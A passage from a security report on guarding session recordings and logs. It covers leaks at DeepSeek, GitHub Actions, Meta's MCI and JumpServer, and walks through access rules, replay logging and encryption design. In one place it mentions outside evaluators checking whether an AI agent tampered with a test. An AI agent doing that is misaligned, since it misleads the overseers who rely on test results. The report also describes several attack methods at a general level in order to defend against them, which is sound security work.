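DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz doesn't say whether anyone else had found it first, but this is plausible because, according to Fortune (2025), Wiz's team found it within minutes using ordinary scanning methods. The date of the oldest entry doesn't show how long the database was open, because DeepSeek may have deleted older entries or put the database online only after starting to collect logs.

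A password or a rule that admitted only connections from DeepSeek's own network would have kept outsiders out. A filter would have been a poor substitute because it could have removed many of the API keys but would have left the chat history and the descriptions of internal systems.

### Secrets that attackers printed into build logs

In March 2025, attackers caused secrets to be written into logs on GitHub. Many software projects use GitHub Actions, a service that runs a set of automated steps, called a workflow, whenever someone changes the code. A workflow might test the new version and then publish it. It often needs credentials, and it logs each run. Developers build workflows partly from components written by other people. More than 23,000 repositories use one such component, `tj-actions/changed-files`, which lists the files that a change affects, according to The Hacker News (2025).

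The attackers altered the component's code and pointed many of its old version labels at the altered version. On GitHub, a label such as `v1.0.0` is a pointer that someone with sufficient access can move to different code, although developers expect it to give them the same code every time. Workflows that nobody had edited for years could therefore start running the altered version.

According to an advisory from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency response centre, the altered code ran a script that searched the memory of the program running the workflow for credentials and printed any it found to the log. In a public repository with public logs, anyone could read them. *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warns that the secrets may appear in the log with two layers of Base64 encoding, so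 a search for their exact text could miss them.

StepSecurity, a company that monitors automated builds, noticed the attack on 14 March when its software flagged an unexpected address in a workflow's network traffic. By the next day it had found several public repositories with leaked secrets in their logs. According to Security Affairs, StepSecurity found no evidence that the code sent the secrets to another computer, but the attackers or anyone else could collect them by opening the logs.

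The 23,000 repositories used the component but are not confirmed victims. A repository could leak a secret to the public only if it ran the altered code during the attack, had credentials in memory while the code ran and published its logs. Private repositories that ran the altered code also wrote secrets to their logs, where anyone with permission to read the logs could find them.

CISA said the exposed secrets included access keys, GitHub tokens, private encryption keys and tokens for npm, a service that distributes JavaScript packages. It told organisations to replace every secret they found. Its advice also covered workflows from 12 March, two days before StepSecurity's estimate of when the attack began.

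CISA says the attackers may have got in through an earlier compromise of another component, `reviewdog/action-setup`, on 11 March. If a build log exposes a token for publishing software, a thief can compromise that software too, by putting malicious code into the next release and reaching everyone who installs it. The attack on Mercor a year later also came through malicious releases of a software package.

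Developers could have protected themselves by using the component's commit hash, a long string calculated from the exact version of the code, instead of a label. Attackers can't make an existing hash refer to different code, as they can with a label. Giving each workflow only the credentials it needs would also have limited the loss. Restricting access to the logs would have stopped strangers from reading them, but the secrets would still have been recorded there.

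### How the cases compare

| | Facebook | Okta | DeepSeek | GitHub workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the records held | Users' passwords | Browser sessions, some with working tokens | Chat history, API keys, internal details | Keys and tokens used in builds |
| Who could read them | Employees, over 20,000 for some tables | Support staff and an intruder | Anyone on the internet | Anyone, for public repositories |
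| Who noticed | Its own engineer | Customers | Outside researchers | A monitoring company |
| Known result | No abuse found in the access records | Intruder hijacked sessions at five customers | Wiz read the database; other visitors unknown | Secrets visible in public logs |
| Main missing safeguard | A filter on the Lite servers | Removal of tokens at upload | A login | References to fixed versions of the component |

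The number of people who could read a store does not reliably predict the harm. Far fewer people could read Okta's support files than DeepSeek's database, but only the Okta case had confirmed break-ins. The intruder at Okta was already looking for something to use, and customers kept uploading fresh tokens. At Facebook, thousands of employees searched tables that contained passwords, but they were apparently looking for other things.

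No single safeguard would have prevented all four leaks. Filtering out credentials would have solved most of the problem at Facebook and Okta. It would still have left the conversations exposed at DeepSeek, and the attackers' encoding could have defeated a simple filter on GitHub. Short retention meant there was less to read at Facebook, but it would not have stopped an intruder who acted within half an hour.

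A company's statement that it found no evidence of misuse is only as reliable as its record of who opened the data. Facebook could name the employees who had queried most of its tables. Okta's investigators spent two weeks looking at the wrong type of log entry, and during that time they could honestly have said that they had found no suspicious downloads in the logs. Investigators of a leak from a recording store should first open a test file by every available route and check that each route leaves a log entry they know how to find.

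These four cases can't show how often recordings leak, because each became public for a reason that doesn't apply to many leaks. Wiz took an interest in DeepSeek because it had become famous. The three Okta customers that published accounts, 1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare, all sell security products and probably watch their own systems more closely than most companies do. Facebook went to its regulator when a journalist was about to publish. A smaller company without a famous product might never learn that someone had read its open database.

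The sample also over-represents credential leaks. Using a stolen token leaves traces, such as a login from an unexpected country, but using a stolen description of a training method leaves none in the laboratory's systems. The law adds to this bias. The Irish regulator could act against Facebook because passwords are personal data, but the same rules don't require a company to report the theft of a training recipe that contains no personal data. OpenAI's silence about the 2023 theft of its design details fits this pattern.

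## Who can open a recording

In 2019 Facebook found that thousands of its employees could search tables containing users' passwords. Seven years later its parent company, Meta, exposed records of what employees had typed and seen on their work laptops, and any colleague could open them. These records were closer to a session recording than the password tables were.

### Meta's recordings of its staff

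Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) in April 2026. *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that software on US employees' work computers would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. Meta wanted to train AI agents on the recordings because its models still struggled with everyday steps such as choosing from a dropdown menu. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, the company promised not to use the data in performance reviews and said it had safeguards for sensitive content. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees they could not opt out on a work laptop.

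In May, Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta tool to track employee mouse clicks on collision course with EU* described a broader programme than Meta had first announced. The tool drew data from more than 200 apps and websites. Some employees complained that it had used up a month's home internet allowance within days. It also captured the words of people who didn't have it installed, such as colleagues abroad whose emails and chat messages appeared on a US employee's screen. Meta told staff that it would separate the data from details identifying the employee, and that it therefore couldn't look up or delete one person's records.

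One employee analysed the tool's log files with Claude's help, and others replicated her analysis. She concluded that Meta had attached MCI to its existing data security software, which gave MCI access to code changes, web addresses and anything employees copied to the clipboard. She also concluded that MCI stored this data less securely, without encryption. People often copy passwords from a password manager, so a clipboard recorder can catch passwords that never appear on screen. Dave Arnold, a Meta spokesperson, called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about them. Her post later disappeared, and he wouldn't say whether Meta had removed it. Outlook Business (2026) repeated the encryption claim without mentioning that it came from an employee's disputed analysis.

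In May, more than 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition warning of "breaches and unauthorized disclosure". On 2 June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's AI division, wrote that the company remained confident in its privacy protections, which had gone through several layers of risk review (Paul (2026), in *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*).

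Sixteen days later, an employee discovered that other staff could open the recordings. Engineers released a patch within four hours, but it didn't close off the data. On 22 June another internal notice warned that employee data was still exposed in 45,000 tables in Hive, a system for storing and querying large amounts of data. According to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, the tables held full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, and data about staff and their performance.

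Meta suspended the programme that day. Bosworth told employees that its implementation had not met the standards in its privacy review. A spokesperson said Meta had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any data. Unlike Facebook's 2019 figures, the statement did not include how many people had opened the tables. It is also unclear when the exposure began.

MCI was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), which cites Business Insider. By then the petition had more than 1,800 signatures. Meta said it had not cancelled the programme and indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned. Meta has not explained how it used the data or whether it trained a model on them. Kasriel said in June that the company had already collected enough to judge the tool's long-term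 value, so it may be in no hurry to restart the programme.

### What carries over from training data to security recordings

Meta's MCI recordings were training data, not security logs. Researchers who build a model need to read and sort its training data, often with programs that copy the data into new tables. A security recording may need only a few viewers, and it must identify the person it shows. The Meta case therefore can't show how well companies guard security recordings. Press accounts of the exposure don't mention any model secrets in the tables.

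However, a keystroke log is just as revealing whether a company keeps it for training or for investigations. Details of a secret project could also enter a laboratory's recordings the way messages from abroad entered Meta's. Even if the laboratory exempts everyone on the project from recording, one of them might message a colleague on another team about a failed training run, and the colleague's recorder would capture the message. The laboratory would have to exempt the chat application too, or guard the colleague's recording as carefully as the project's own files.

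The failed patch suggests that after changing the permissions on a recording store, an engineer should try to open a recording from an ordinary employee's account. If the data are in thousands of tables, a correct permission setting in one place is weak evidence that access is restricted.

### Session replays that needed no login

JumpServer is an open-source gateway through which administrators log in to a company's other machines. It records their sessions for later replay. In September 2023 its developers disclosed that outsiders could download these replays without logging in, according to *CVE-2023-42442 Detail* in NVD, the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. The flaw affected versions from 3.0.0 onward and was fixed in 3.5.5 and 3.6.4.

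JumpServer's interface for programs applied two tests to each request for session records. One concerned the visitor's role, and the other whether the visitor was assigned to the session. The code joined them with "or". If *A* is the set of people who pass the role test and *B* the set who pass the assignment test, the interface admitted

*A* ∪ *B*,

which means everyone who passed either one. A mistake in one test was therefore enough to open the store, however strict the other was. Replacing "or" with "and" would have caused a different problem, because an auditor with the right role may not be assigned to the session she needs to review. A sounder rule first requires a login and then applies either test. If *L* is the set of people who have logged in, that rule admits only *L* ∩ (*A* ∪ *B*).

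Replays in cloud storage such as Amazon's S3 were not affected. NVD doesn't explain why, but cloud storage normally runs its own access check before releasing a file. A fault in JumpServer's check would then not be enough to expose the recording.

The published severity scores don't reflect what a replay might contain. According to GCVE (2023), another vulnerability database, GitHub scored the flaw 8.2 out of 10 but rated its effect on confidentiality "none", even though the flaw gives recordings to strangers. NIST, the US standards agency, rated the effect on confidentiality "low" and scored the flaw 5.3. A laboratory whose replays show its training methods could reasonably change NIST's confidentiality rating to "high", which alone would raise the score to 7.5 under the standard formula. A team that schedules repairs only by published score could fix this flaw later than it should.

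No victims have been named publicly. In September 2024 CISA noted that demonstration code existed and that attackers could automate the attack. A statistical forecast from November 2026 gives a 63 per cent chance that someone will try to exploit the flaw within a month. That figure covers attempts anywhere on the internet, and they would fail against an updated server.

### Labelling a recording by what it shows

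NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue from which organisations select security measures. Two of its entries, AU-14 and AU-9, apply directly to session recordings. Under AU-14, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AU-14 Session Audit*, an organisation gives chosen users or roles the ability to record, view, hear or log the content of a session under set circumstances, and consults its lawyers. AU-9 requires the organisation to protect audit information from unauthorised reading, changes and deletion, and to alert chosen staff when it detects any of these.

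AU-9 covers information that an organisation needs for auditing. A company could argue that it does not cover training data such as Meta's, even if the data contain the same keystrokes as a security recording. A laboratory would do better to apply AU-9's protections to every session recording, whatever its purpose.

The first step is to decide how sensitive each recording is, and a sensible rule is to give it the level of the most sensitive thing it shows. If a session contains seven hours of routine work and ten seconds of an unreleased model's configuration, the recording gets the configuration's level. Sometimes that level is too low. A model's number of layers and its width may each seem minor, but together they give an estimate of its size. NIST's control AC-16(1) covers this case by calling for updated labels when people combine information, since the combination may have different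 characteristics from its parts.

Under this rule, long recordings tend to get the top label. Suppose each hour of work has a 2 per cent chance of showing something top secret, independently of the other hours. An eight-hour recording then has a 15 per cent chance of needing the top label (1 − 0.98⁸), and a 40-hour one has a 55 per cent chance. If most recordings carry the top label, reviewers will routinely ask for top-level access, and the label will do little to limit who can open a recording. Dividing recordings into hourly segments avoids this problem, as long as access to one segment doesn't automatically give access to the rest.

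A laboratory makes too many recordings for people to watch and label each one. It can instead set a recording's access level according to the systems used in the session, so that a recording of any session on the cluster holding an unreleased model gets the same level as that model. This method would have missed the passwords in Facebook's logs, because nobody expected the logging servers to contain any.

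### Keeping the recorded person away from the record

An engineer who steals a checkpoint may be able to delete the recording of the theft if she also administers the recording store. In AU-9(4), NIST recommends limiting control of the logging system to a subset of privileged users, because administrators who are under audit could switch it off or alter its records. AU-9(6) gives selected users read-only access to the records.

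These limits work better if the recordings are stored on a different machine from the one recorded, as AU-9(2) specifies. Otherwise an intruder who takes over the research server also gets its recordings. A stricter measure, AU-9(1), uses hardware on which nobody can overwrite a file, but this also prevents anyone from removing a leaked key.

Digital signatures can reveal tampering but can't prevent it. The recorder calculates a short fingerprint of each file, called a hash, and signs it with a private key. If someone later cuts out two minutes, the file no longer matches its signed hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check this. AU-9(3) describes this method. A valid signature proves only that the file is unchanged, and doesn't stop a thief from reading it.

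The recorded person also shouldn't be able to prevent the recording. In Teleport, administrators give users roles, which are bundles of permissions. Teleport's *Session Recording and Playback* explains that the gateway records a desktop session if even one of the user's roles has recording switched on. This is an "or" rule like the one that made JumpServer's store easier to open, but here it makes recording harder to avoid, because acquiring an extra role without recording doesn't switch recording off.

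Meta's pause button breaks this principle. This is acceptable for training data, because Meta loses only a little data when someone pauses for half an hour, but the same gap in a security recording could leave out important events.

### Access to one recording, for a reason and for a time

Products differ in who can watch recordings by default. Grafana, whose monitoring software can replay visits to a website, lets every basic role watch, including Viewer, the most limited one that has access. Removing the permission from Viewer doesn't remove it from Editor, Admin or Grafana Admin, which each have their own copy. Teleport's roles allow nothing by default, and a rule that denies access overrides one that grants it. An administrator who forgets a setting in Teleport will probably hear from someone who can't do their job, whereas a setting forgotten in Grafana leaves recordings open.

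The number of readers matters because an intruder needs only one of their accounts. If *N* people can open a store and each account has a chance *c* of falling into an intruder's hands in a year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *c*)ᴺ.

Let *c* be one in 1,000. With 5,000 readers, the chance is 99.3 per cent. With 20, it is 2 per cent. (The formula assumes that the accounts fall independently, though in practice one phishing campaign may catch several.)

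Time limits reduce the risk further. Suppose each of the 20 readers can open a recording on only two days of the year, and an intruder controls an account only briefly before somebody notices. The chance that the intruder has the account while it can open the recording is then about 20 × 0.001 × 2/365, or one in 9,000. But an intruder who stays unnoticed for months can wait for the right day or use the account to request access.

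A request to open a recording should state a reason that others can check, such as the number of an incident under investigation. The approval should cover only the recordings that the incident involves. Citrix's *Playback permissions* describes a product that comes close to this. An administrator can limit a viewer to recordings from particular users, groups or applications. Administrators can also mark recordings as restricted, which by default prevents even the product's read-only administrators from playing them.

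Such limits would have helped at Okta, where an intruder used one service account to open files from 134 customers. If the account could have opened a customer's files only while support staff were working on that customer's case, the intruder would have found far fewer files. BeyondTrust might still have been a victim, because its case was active at the time.

These rules also require each recording to be linked to the person whose session it shows. Meta removed that link when it separated the MCI data from employees' identities, so it could not have limited a manager to one team's recordings or easily told an employee whether the exposure included hers. Removing names protects employees if the data leak, but only partly, because their chats and emails often reveal who they are.

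### Two people for the most sensitive recordings

A laboratory can require two people to approve each viewing of a recording if one dishonest reader could do serious damage with it. NIST's two-person rule, AU-9(5), covers only moving or deleting audit information. The reasoning for extending it to viewing is similar, because a deleted recording may be impossible to replace and a laboratory can't make a reader forget a training recipe.

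The second person helps only if they read the requests. If they approve nine in ten without reading them, they stop at most one dishonest request in ten. NIST recommends rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. Keeping the number of requests small also helps, so the rule should cover only the top level. In an emergency, such as an intrusion at night, an investigator should be able to open recordings without waiting for a colleague, but the next day someone should review what she opened.

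### Logging every replay

A replay log records who opened a recording, when and why they opened it, which part they watched and whether they downloaded it. The log should be stored on a system that viewers can't alter, for the same reason that engineers shouldn't control recordings of their own work.

The access log must cover every way of reaching the content, including direct downloads and requests from programs. Okta's investigators lost two weeks because they searched for only one of two kinds of log entry. The log must also cover live viewing, since a live viewer learns as much as someone who plays the recording later. AU-14(3) provides for authorised staff to watch and hear a session as it happens.

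The replay log can also become a source of leaks. An investigator who finds a stolen key may search the store for its exact text to see where else it appears. If the log saves search terms, it now contains the key. The logging software can mask known credentials in search terms, or save a hash of each term instead of the term itself.

Logging who opens each recording deters some people from taking what they see and narrows the investigation afterwards, but it doesn't stop a reader who has permission. It can also trigger an alarm if, say, someone who normally opens two recordings a month opens 40 in an hour.

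The table applies these rules to the leaks described so far.

| Leak | Access rule that would have helped most | What it would have left exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords in Facebook's logs | Access to each table for a stated reason | Passwords in front of engineers with a good reason to query the logs |
| Okta's support files | Access limited to open cases, with a log of every download route | Files in cases that were open during the intrusion |
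| DeepSeek's log database | A login | Everything, to any employee with a login and no further limits |
| GitHub's build logs | Logs readable only by the project's own developers | Secrets in the logs, in front of those developers |
| Meta's MCI recordings | Tables closed by default, with a test from an ordinary account | Recordings in front of the researchers who used them |
| JumpServer's replays | A second check outside JumpServer, such as a cloud store's | Replays in front of anyone who passes both checks |

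Meta and JumpServer both had access rules, but the software failed to enforce them. Adding more rules to the same software would have achieved little. For example, a two-person rule would not have helped if JumpServer's programming interface gave the file to anyone who requested it.

### Indexes, summaries and clips

Even a well-guarded recording can leak through files made from it, and a search index is easy to overlook. To make searches fast, the index lists the words in the recordings and where each occurs, so anyone who can read the index file can see much of the text.

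The search page can leak information too. If it reports "1 result that you don't have permission to open", an employee who searches for "diverged" and a project's name learns that the project had a failed run. If the search also accepts the beginning of a word, it can reveal a whole key. The employee tries each next character and keeps the one that still produces a result. With 64 possible characters, a 40-character key takes at most 40 × 64 = 2,560 searches, which a short script could finish in minutes. Before counting the results, the search software should drop any recording that the user can't open.

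Summaries are shorter than the original recordings but may keep the most valuable part. Teleport's feature for summarising recordings with a language model is off by default. According to Teleport, it also rates each session's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and a newer version adds a timeline. A summary of the training log discussed earlier might include "The user restarted the run with less code data after three failures", which a security analyst would consider harmless but a competitor could use. The company that runs the language model also receives the session unless the laboratory runs the model itself.

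Teleport can pass the risk ratings on to a company's other alerting tools. A rating alone reveals little, but if a laboratory also forwards the summary, everyone on the alert list can read it.

NIST includes audit reports in the information that AU-9 protects, so a summary of a security recording should have the same protection as the recording. The simplest way is to copy the recording's label to everything made from it. Someone may later want to share a summary more widely because it no longer contains anything sensitive. Under AC-16(9), labels change only through an approved process, which could mean that a person reads the summary before lowering its level.

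Exports are harder to control, because a downloaded file no longer depends on the store's permissions. If an engineer attaches a 20-second clip of an error to a support ticket, everyone who can read the ticket can watch the clip, even after the engineer loses access to the original. AU-9(5) can cover exports, since downloading a recording moves a copy of it, so a laboratory could require two people to approve each export. NIST's AU-10(3) describes a chain of custody, which documents each person who handled a piece of evidence, when they received it and why. The laboratory can use this record to look for copies when it deletes the original.

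For routine faults, a link to the relevant moment in the recording works better than a clip, because the store checks permission each time someone opens the link and the replay log records that they opened it. A colleague with permission to watch can still take a screenshot.

### What outside evaluators need to see

Some people outside a laboratory need to read its recordings to do their job. An evaluator investigating whether an AI agent tampered with a test, for example, needs to see what the agent did and in what order. A model's summary may leave out the suspicious step, and masking long passages of the transcript may hide it.

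The laboratory may have secrets that don't matter to the evaluation, such as the model architectures that Anthropic told its staff to withhold from METR. Withholding them is fairly easy with a design document but harder with an agent transcript, where the number of layers may appear in a configuration file that the agent opened. The laboratory could mask such values and mark each place where it did so. If a masked passage looks important, the evaluator could ask someone both sides trust to read the original.

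An evaluator doesn't always need access to the whole store. If a fraction *s* of the transcripts show a problem and the evaluator reads *n* chosen at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

If one transcript in 100 shows a problem, an evaluator needs 300 transcripts for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If one in 10,000 does, the evaluator needs about 30,000 and will probably have to search them with software. In either case the evaluator has to choose the sample, because the laboratory could otherwise leave out transcripts that show the problem.

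Evaluators can read the records on the laboratory's own machines, with downloads switched off. This avoids creating a second store at another organisation. The lawsuits over the Mercor breach illustrate the risk of such a store with their claims about screenshots of contractors' devices. But evaluators need to keep evidence for their conclusions, because the laboratory could later dispute what the records contained. One compromise is for evaluators to take away signed hashes of the files and leave the files behind. The laboratory must then keep the files so that, in a dispute, it can produce them and the evaluators can check that they still match the hashes.

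Access rules can interfere with an independent review. If the laboratory must approve a reason for opening each recording, it can refuse or delay inconvenient requests, so both sides should agree in advance on which projects and dates the evaluator can read freely. The replay log shows which transcripts the evaluator opened and how long they spent on each, so the team under review could use it to guess what the evaluator suspects. The laboratory's security staff need that log in case someone steals the evaluator's account, but the team under review shouldn't be able to read it until the evaluation is over.

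## Encrypting recordings and guarding the keys

A recording store's access rules apply only to people who go through its software. They don't stop someone who copies the files straight from a cloud bucket or finds an old backup disk. If the recordings are encrypted, those copies are unreadable without the key. The laboratory then has to guard a few kilobytes of keys instead of terabytes of recordings. Anyone who is allowed to watch a recording still sees it in readable form.

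### How one recording gets its keys

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data. It is fast enough for video, but a server that encrypts its own recordings this way holds a key that can also decrypt them. With public-key encryption, anyone who has the public key can encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it. This is much slower and works only on short messages. RSA, a common method, can encrypt at most 446 bytes at a time in a typical configuration with a 4,096-bit key, which is less than six full lines of terminal text.

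Envelope encryption uses the fast method for the recording and the slow one for the recording's key. According to IETF's *HPKE* (2020), a draft of a newer standard, designers have combined the two since the early days of public-key cryptography. For a session recording, it works like this:

1. The laboratory creates a key pair inside a hardware security module, a device that calculates with a private key but doesn't release it. Every machine that records gets a copy of the public key.
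2. When a session starts, the recorder generates a random data key, typically of 256 bits.
3. The recorder encrypts the session's output with the data key as the output arrives.
4. It locks the data key with the public key and stores the result next to the encrypted recording.
5. At the end of the session, it erases its own copy of the data key.
6. When an authorised reviewer asks to watch, the replay service sends the locked data key to the hardware module. The module unlocks it, and the service uses it to decrypt the recording.

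VideoSDK's *Recording Encryption*, documentation for a service that records online meetings, describes the three files produced by encrypting a recording. The first holds the encrypted video. The second holds the data key, a starting value for the encryption and a tag that reveals tampering, which total 60 bytes before they are themselves encrypted. The third lists the settings needed for decryption.

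Small numbers show how step 4 works. Let the public key be the pair (3, 55) and the data key be 7. The recorder raises 7 to the power 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 55:

7³ = 343, which leaves 13.

The private key is 27. To reverse the calculation, the module divides 13²⁷ by 55, which leaves a remainder of 7. Anyone who notices that 55 is 5 × 11 can work out the private key, so a 4,096-bit key uses a number of about 1,233 digits, which nobody knows how to factor.

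A number that large creates a different problem for short data keys. The cube of a 256-bit key has at most 768 bits, so the remainder after dividing it by a 4,096-bit number is the cube itself, and a thief could recover the key by taking the cube root. OAEP, a standard way of preparing the data key, prevents this by mixing the key with random bytes and stretching it to nearly 4,096 bits before encryption.

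After step 5, the recorder can't read the recording it has just made. An intruder who takes over a research server on Friday therefore can't open the recordings made there from Monday to Thursday, but can still read Friday's sessions as they happen, because the text passes through the server's memory before encryption.

### Teleport's four recording modes

Teleport's *Encrypted Session Recordings* describes a form of envelope encryption that uses 4,096-bit RSA keys with OAEP. A central program called the Auth Service manages the keys. Two settings determine where the encryption happens. The first is whether the company records on the server the researcher is using or on a proxy, which passes traffic between her and the server. The second is whether the company sends the recording to the Auth Service continuously or uploads it when the session ends.

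| Mode | Who records | Who encrypts | Where readable session text passes through memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| `node` | Server | Server, before writing to disk | Server |
| `node-sync` | Server | Auth Service, before storage | Server and Auth Service |
| `proxy` | Proxy | Proxy, before writing to disk | Server and proxy |
| `proxy-sync` | Proxy | Auth Service, before storage | Server, proxy and Auth Service |

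The upload modes keep a file on the recording machine's disk throughout the session. After a crash, Teleport can take about 35 minutes from the restart to finish the upload. Encrypting before the first write protects the file during that time. The continuous modes leave no such file, but Teleport ends the session if it can't send an event to the Auth Service, so a network fault can disconnect a researcher mid-session.

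Teleport considers recording at the proxy less secure than recording at the server. An intruder on the proxy can read decrypted traffic and users' keys in the proxy's memory, and one proxy may serve many research servers. For a laboratory, the `node` setting, which records at the server, keeps readable text in the fewest places.

Only the Auth Service decrypts recordings for replay. Teleport's player can't open a file taken directly from the bucket, but an authorised user can play the same session by entering its ID. However, Teleport's download command decrypts the recording, so the copy on the reviewer's laptop is readable.

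Optional features make further readable copies. Teleport's *Session Recording Search* explains that the search feature sends session summaries and users' search queries to an outside or self-hosted model, which turns them into lists of numbers for matching. A separate database holds the index. A laboratory that turns on recording encryption should also check how it protects that database.

Alerts forwarded to a company's monitoring tools are another readable copy of session information, and they can contain more than a risk rating. The sample alert in Teleport's *Session Recording Summaries* includes the user's name, the server's name and a one-sentence description of the session.

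### Where the private key is kept

By default, Teleport stores its private keys as ordinary data in its own database, not in a hardware module. This database is separate from the bucket of recordings, so a thief who steals only the bucket gains little. But when Teleport announced support for hardware modules, it acknowledged that anyone who compromises the database also gets the private key stored there. It was discussing the keys that issue users' certificates, but the recording keys are kept in the same storage.

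The default therefore helps only if a thief is unlikely to get both stores. Someone who steals a cloud administrator's account with access to both the database and the bucket, or a backup containing both, can read every recording.

The alternatives are a hardware module or a cloud provider's key service. Teleport offers hardware modules only to its Enterprise customers. The table compares the results of different thefts, assuming the recordings are encrypted and the thief hasn't downloaded any readable copies.

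| What the thief controls | Keys in Teleport's database | Keys in a hardware module |
|---|---|---|
| The bucket | Unreadable files, with their sizes and dates | The same |
| The bucket and the database | Every recording | Unreadable files |
| A recorded server | New sessions on that server | The same |
| A reviewer's account | Everything that reviewer may open | The same |
| The Auth Service | Every recording, plus keys that keep working on stolen copies | Whatever the thief unlocks before losing access |

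The last cell offers limited reassurance, because a hardware module keeps its private key but has to release data keys for the replay service to work. If a store has 100,000 recordings with one data key each, and the module can unlock 100 keys a second, an intruder in control of the Auth Service could unlock them all in 17 minutes. At 32 bytes each, the keys would fit in a 3.2-megabyte file, which the intruder could use at any time on a stolen copy of the bucket. If the laboratory limits the module to 200 keys a day, the same theft takes 500 days. Normal reviewing rarely needs more than that, so an alarm on the number of unlocked keys should produce few false alerts. The module or key service has to enforce the limit, because the intruder controls the Auth Service.

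Changing keys regularly limits the damage if one is stolen. Teleport's *Rotating Session Recording Encryption Keys* describes two steps. First, Teleport adds a new key, and either key can open new recordings until the administrator completes the change. Teleport then encrypts only with the new key and keeps the old one to replay older recordings.

Either of two keys can open a recording without a second copy of it, because the software only needs to encrypt the short data key separately with each one. Valsorda describes this method in age, an open encryption format whose file header can hold the data key encrypted separately for each recipient.

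If the encryption key changes every month and recordings are kept for a year, one stolen key opens about a twelfth of them. But if all twelve keys are in the same database, an intruder will probably take them together. Changing the key after a theft protects only future recordings, because the old key still opens any older ones the thief has copied.

A laboratory can also use different keys for different projects, so that someone who steals the key for routine engineering sessions can't open recordings of work on an unreleased model. HashiCorp's rival access gateway, Boundary, separates keys by purpose for the same reason, according to *Data encryption in Boundary*. Teleport's recording settings apply to a whole cluster (one installation and its machines), so a laboratory might need a second cluster for its most secret project.

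### Decrypting on the reviewer's device

No central service can decrypt every recording made with Keeper Security's gateway. Keeper's *Session Recording & Playback* explains that the customer runs the gateway, which encrypts each session with a separate key. Keeper's cloud stores the encrypted file. When a user opens a recording, her copy of Keeper's software downloads and decrypts it. She needs both a role that allows viewing and access to the entry for the recorded machine.

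Keeper says its staff can't read the recordings, and neither could an intruder in its cloud. That makes the gateway and users' devices the main targets. A reviewer's laptop has to handle the key, so malware there could copy it. The copied key would still open a stolen recording after the reviewer lost permission. In Teleport's design, the key stays with the Auth Service, and a reviewer who loses permission keeps only what she has already watched or downloaded.

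Keeper Security's *Session recording and playback for privileged access* also advertises a feature that analyses sessions as they happen, ends risky ones and summarises every recording. Software must read a session to do that, and neither document explains where that software runs. A laboratory should find out before relying on the promise that only authorised users can read the content. Text recordings can also be exported from Keeper as raw text files, though the company says video recordings can't.

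Other products encrypt later. Akeyless' *RDP Recordings*, which covers recordings of remote Windows desktops, lists an option to encrypt the video after the software has encoded it, so a readable version of the whole video exists for at least a short time. The customer can also store the finished recordings on the access server itself, where an intruder would find them together.

### Windows Recall

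Microsoft's Recall shows what encryption can and cannot protect on one computer. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds, extracts the text and lets the user search everything that has appeared on the screen. Microsoft planned to release it on 18 June 2024. Tkachenko reported on the Windows news site Winaero that Microsoft delayed the release after people who tried an early version found that it saved this data without encryption. Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher, published a program, TotalRecall, that extracted the contents of Recall's database.

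Microsoft then redesigned the product. It explained in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, and that each screenshot would have its own encryption key. The keys can be used only inside an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the computer's administrator can't read. A security chip in the computer protects the keys, and the user has to prove her identity with Windows Hello, Microsoft's face and fingerprint login, before the enclave releases anything. The search index is encrypted too.

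Recall has a filter, on by default, that looks for passwords, national ID numbers and credit card numbers. Microsoft claims only that the filter "helps reduce" how much of this information Recall stores.

Recall returned in April 2025. In March 2026, Hagenah told Microsoft about a new way to extract its contents, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. Recall's enclave has to send decrypted screenshots to another program, `AIXHost.exe`, which displays them. That program runs outside the enclave, and other software under the same user's account can insert code into it. Hagenah therefore didn't have to break the encryption or the enclave, which he called "rock solid". His new tool inserts code without administrator rights, waits for the user to log in to Recall and then collects screenshots, their text and details such as window titles. Windows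 Central reports that the access can continue long after the user has stopped using Recall.

Microsoft closed the case on 3 April 2026, saying that the behaviour fell within Recall's documented design. The 2024 description did list the display program as untrusted. However, Microsoft also claimed in that description that time limits on access would restrict malware that tried to "ride along" with a user's login, which is how Hagenah's tool works.

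Microsoft has a reasonable point, since malware running as the user can often take its own screenshots. But those screenshots show only what appears after the infection. An archive like Recall's also gives the malware everything the user has kept from before, possibly months of work, even if the archive is strongly encrypted.

A laboratory's replay page has the same weakness. Malware on a reviewer's laptop can capture a recording when she opens it, without attacking the hardware module. The laboratory can limit the loss by decrypting one recording per approval instead of unlocking the whole store when she logs in. It can also have reviewers watch sensitive recordings on a machine they don't use for email or ordinary browsing.

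Hagenah also found that a program running under an ordinary user account could delete Recall's data without logging in to Recall, so encrypting recordings doesn't stop someone from destroying the evidence in them.

### Proving that a recording is genuine

Encryption also doesn't prove where a recording came from. Anyone with the public key can make up a session, encrypt it with a new data key and encrypt that key with the public key, and the result will decrypt without an error. The only protection against this forgery is a check on who may add files to the store, and such checks can fail. In 2026 Teleport fixed a high-severity flaw in the API for encrypted recordings that could have let an attacker upload recordings, according to its release notes for version 18.7.6.

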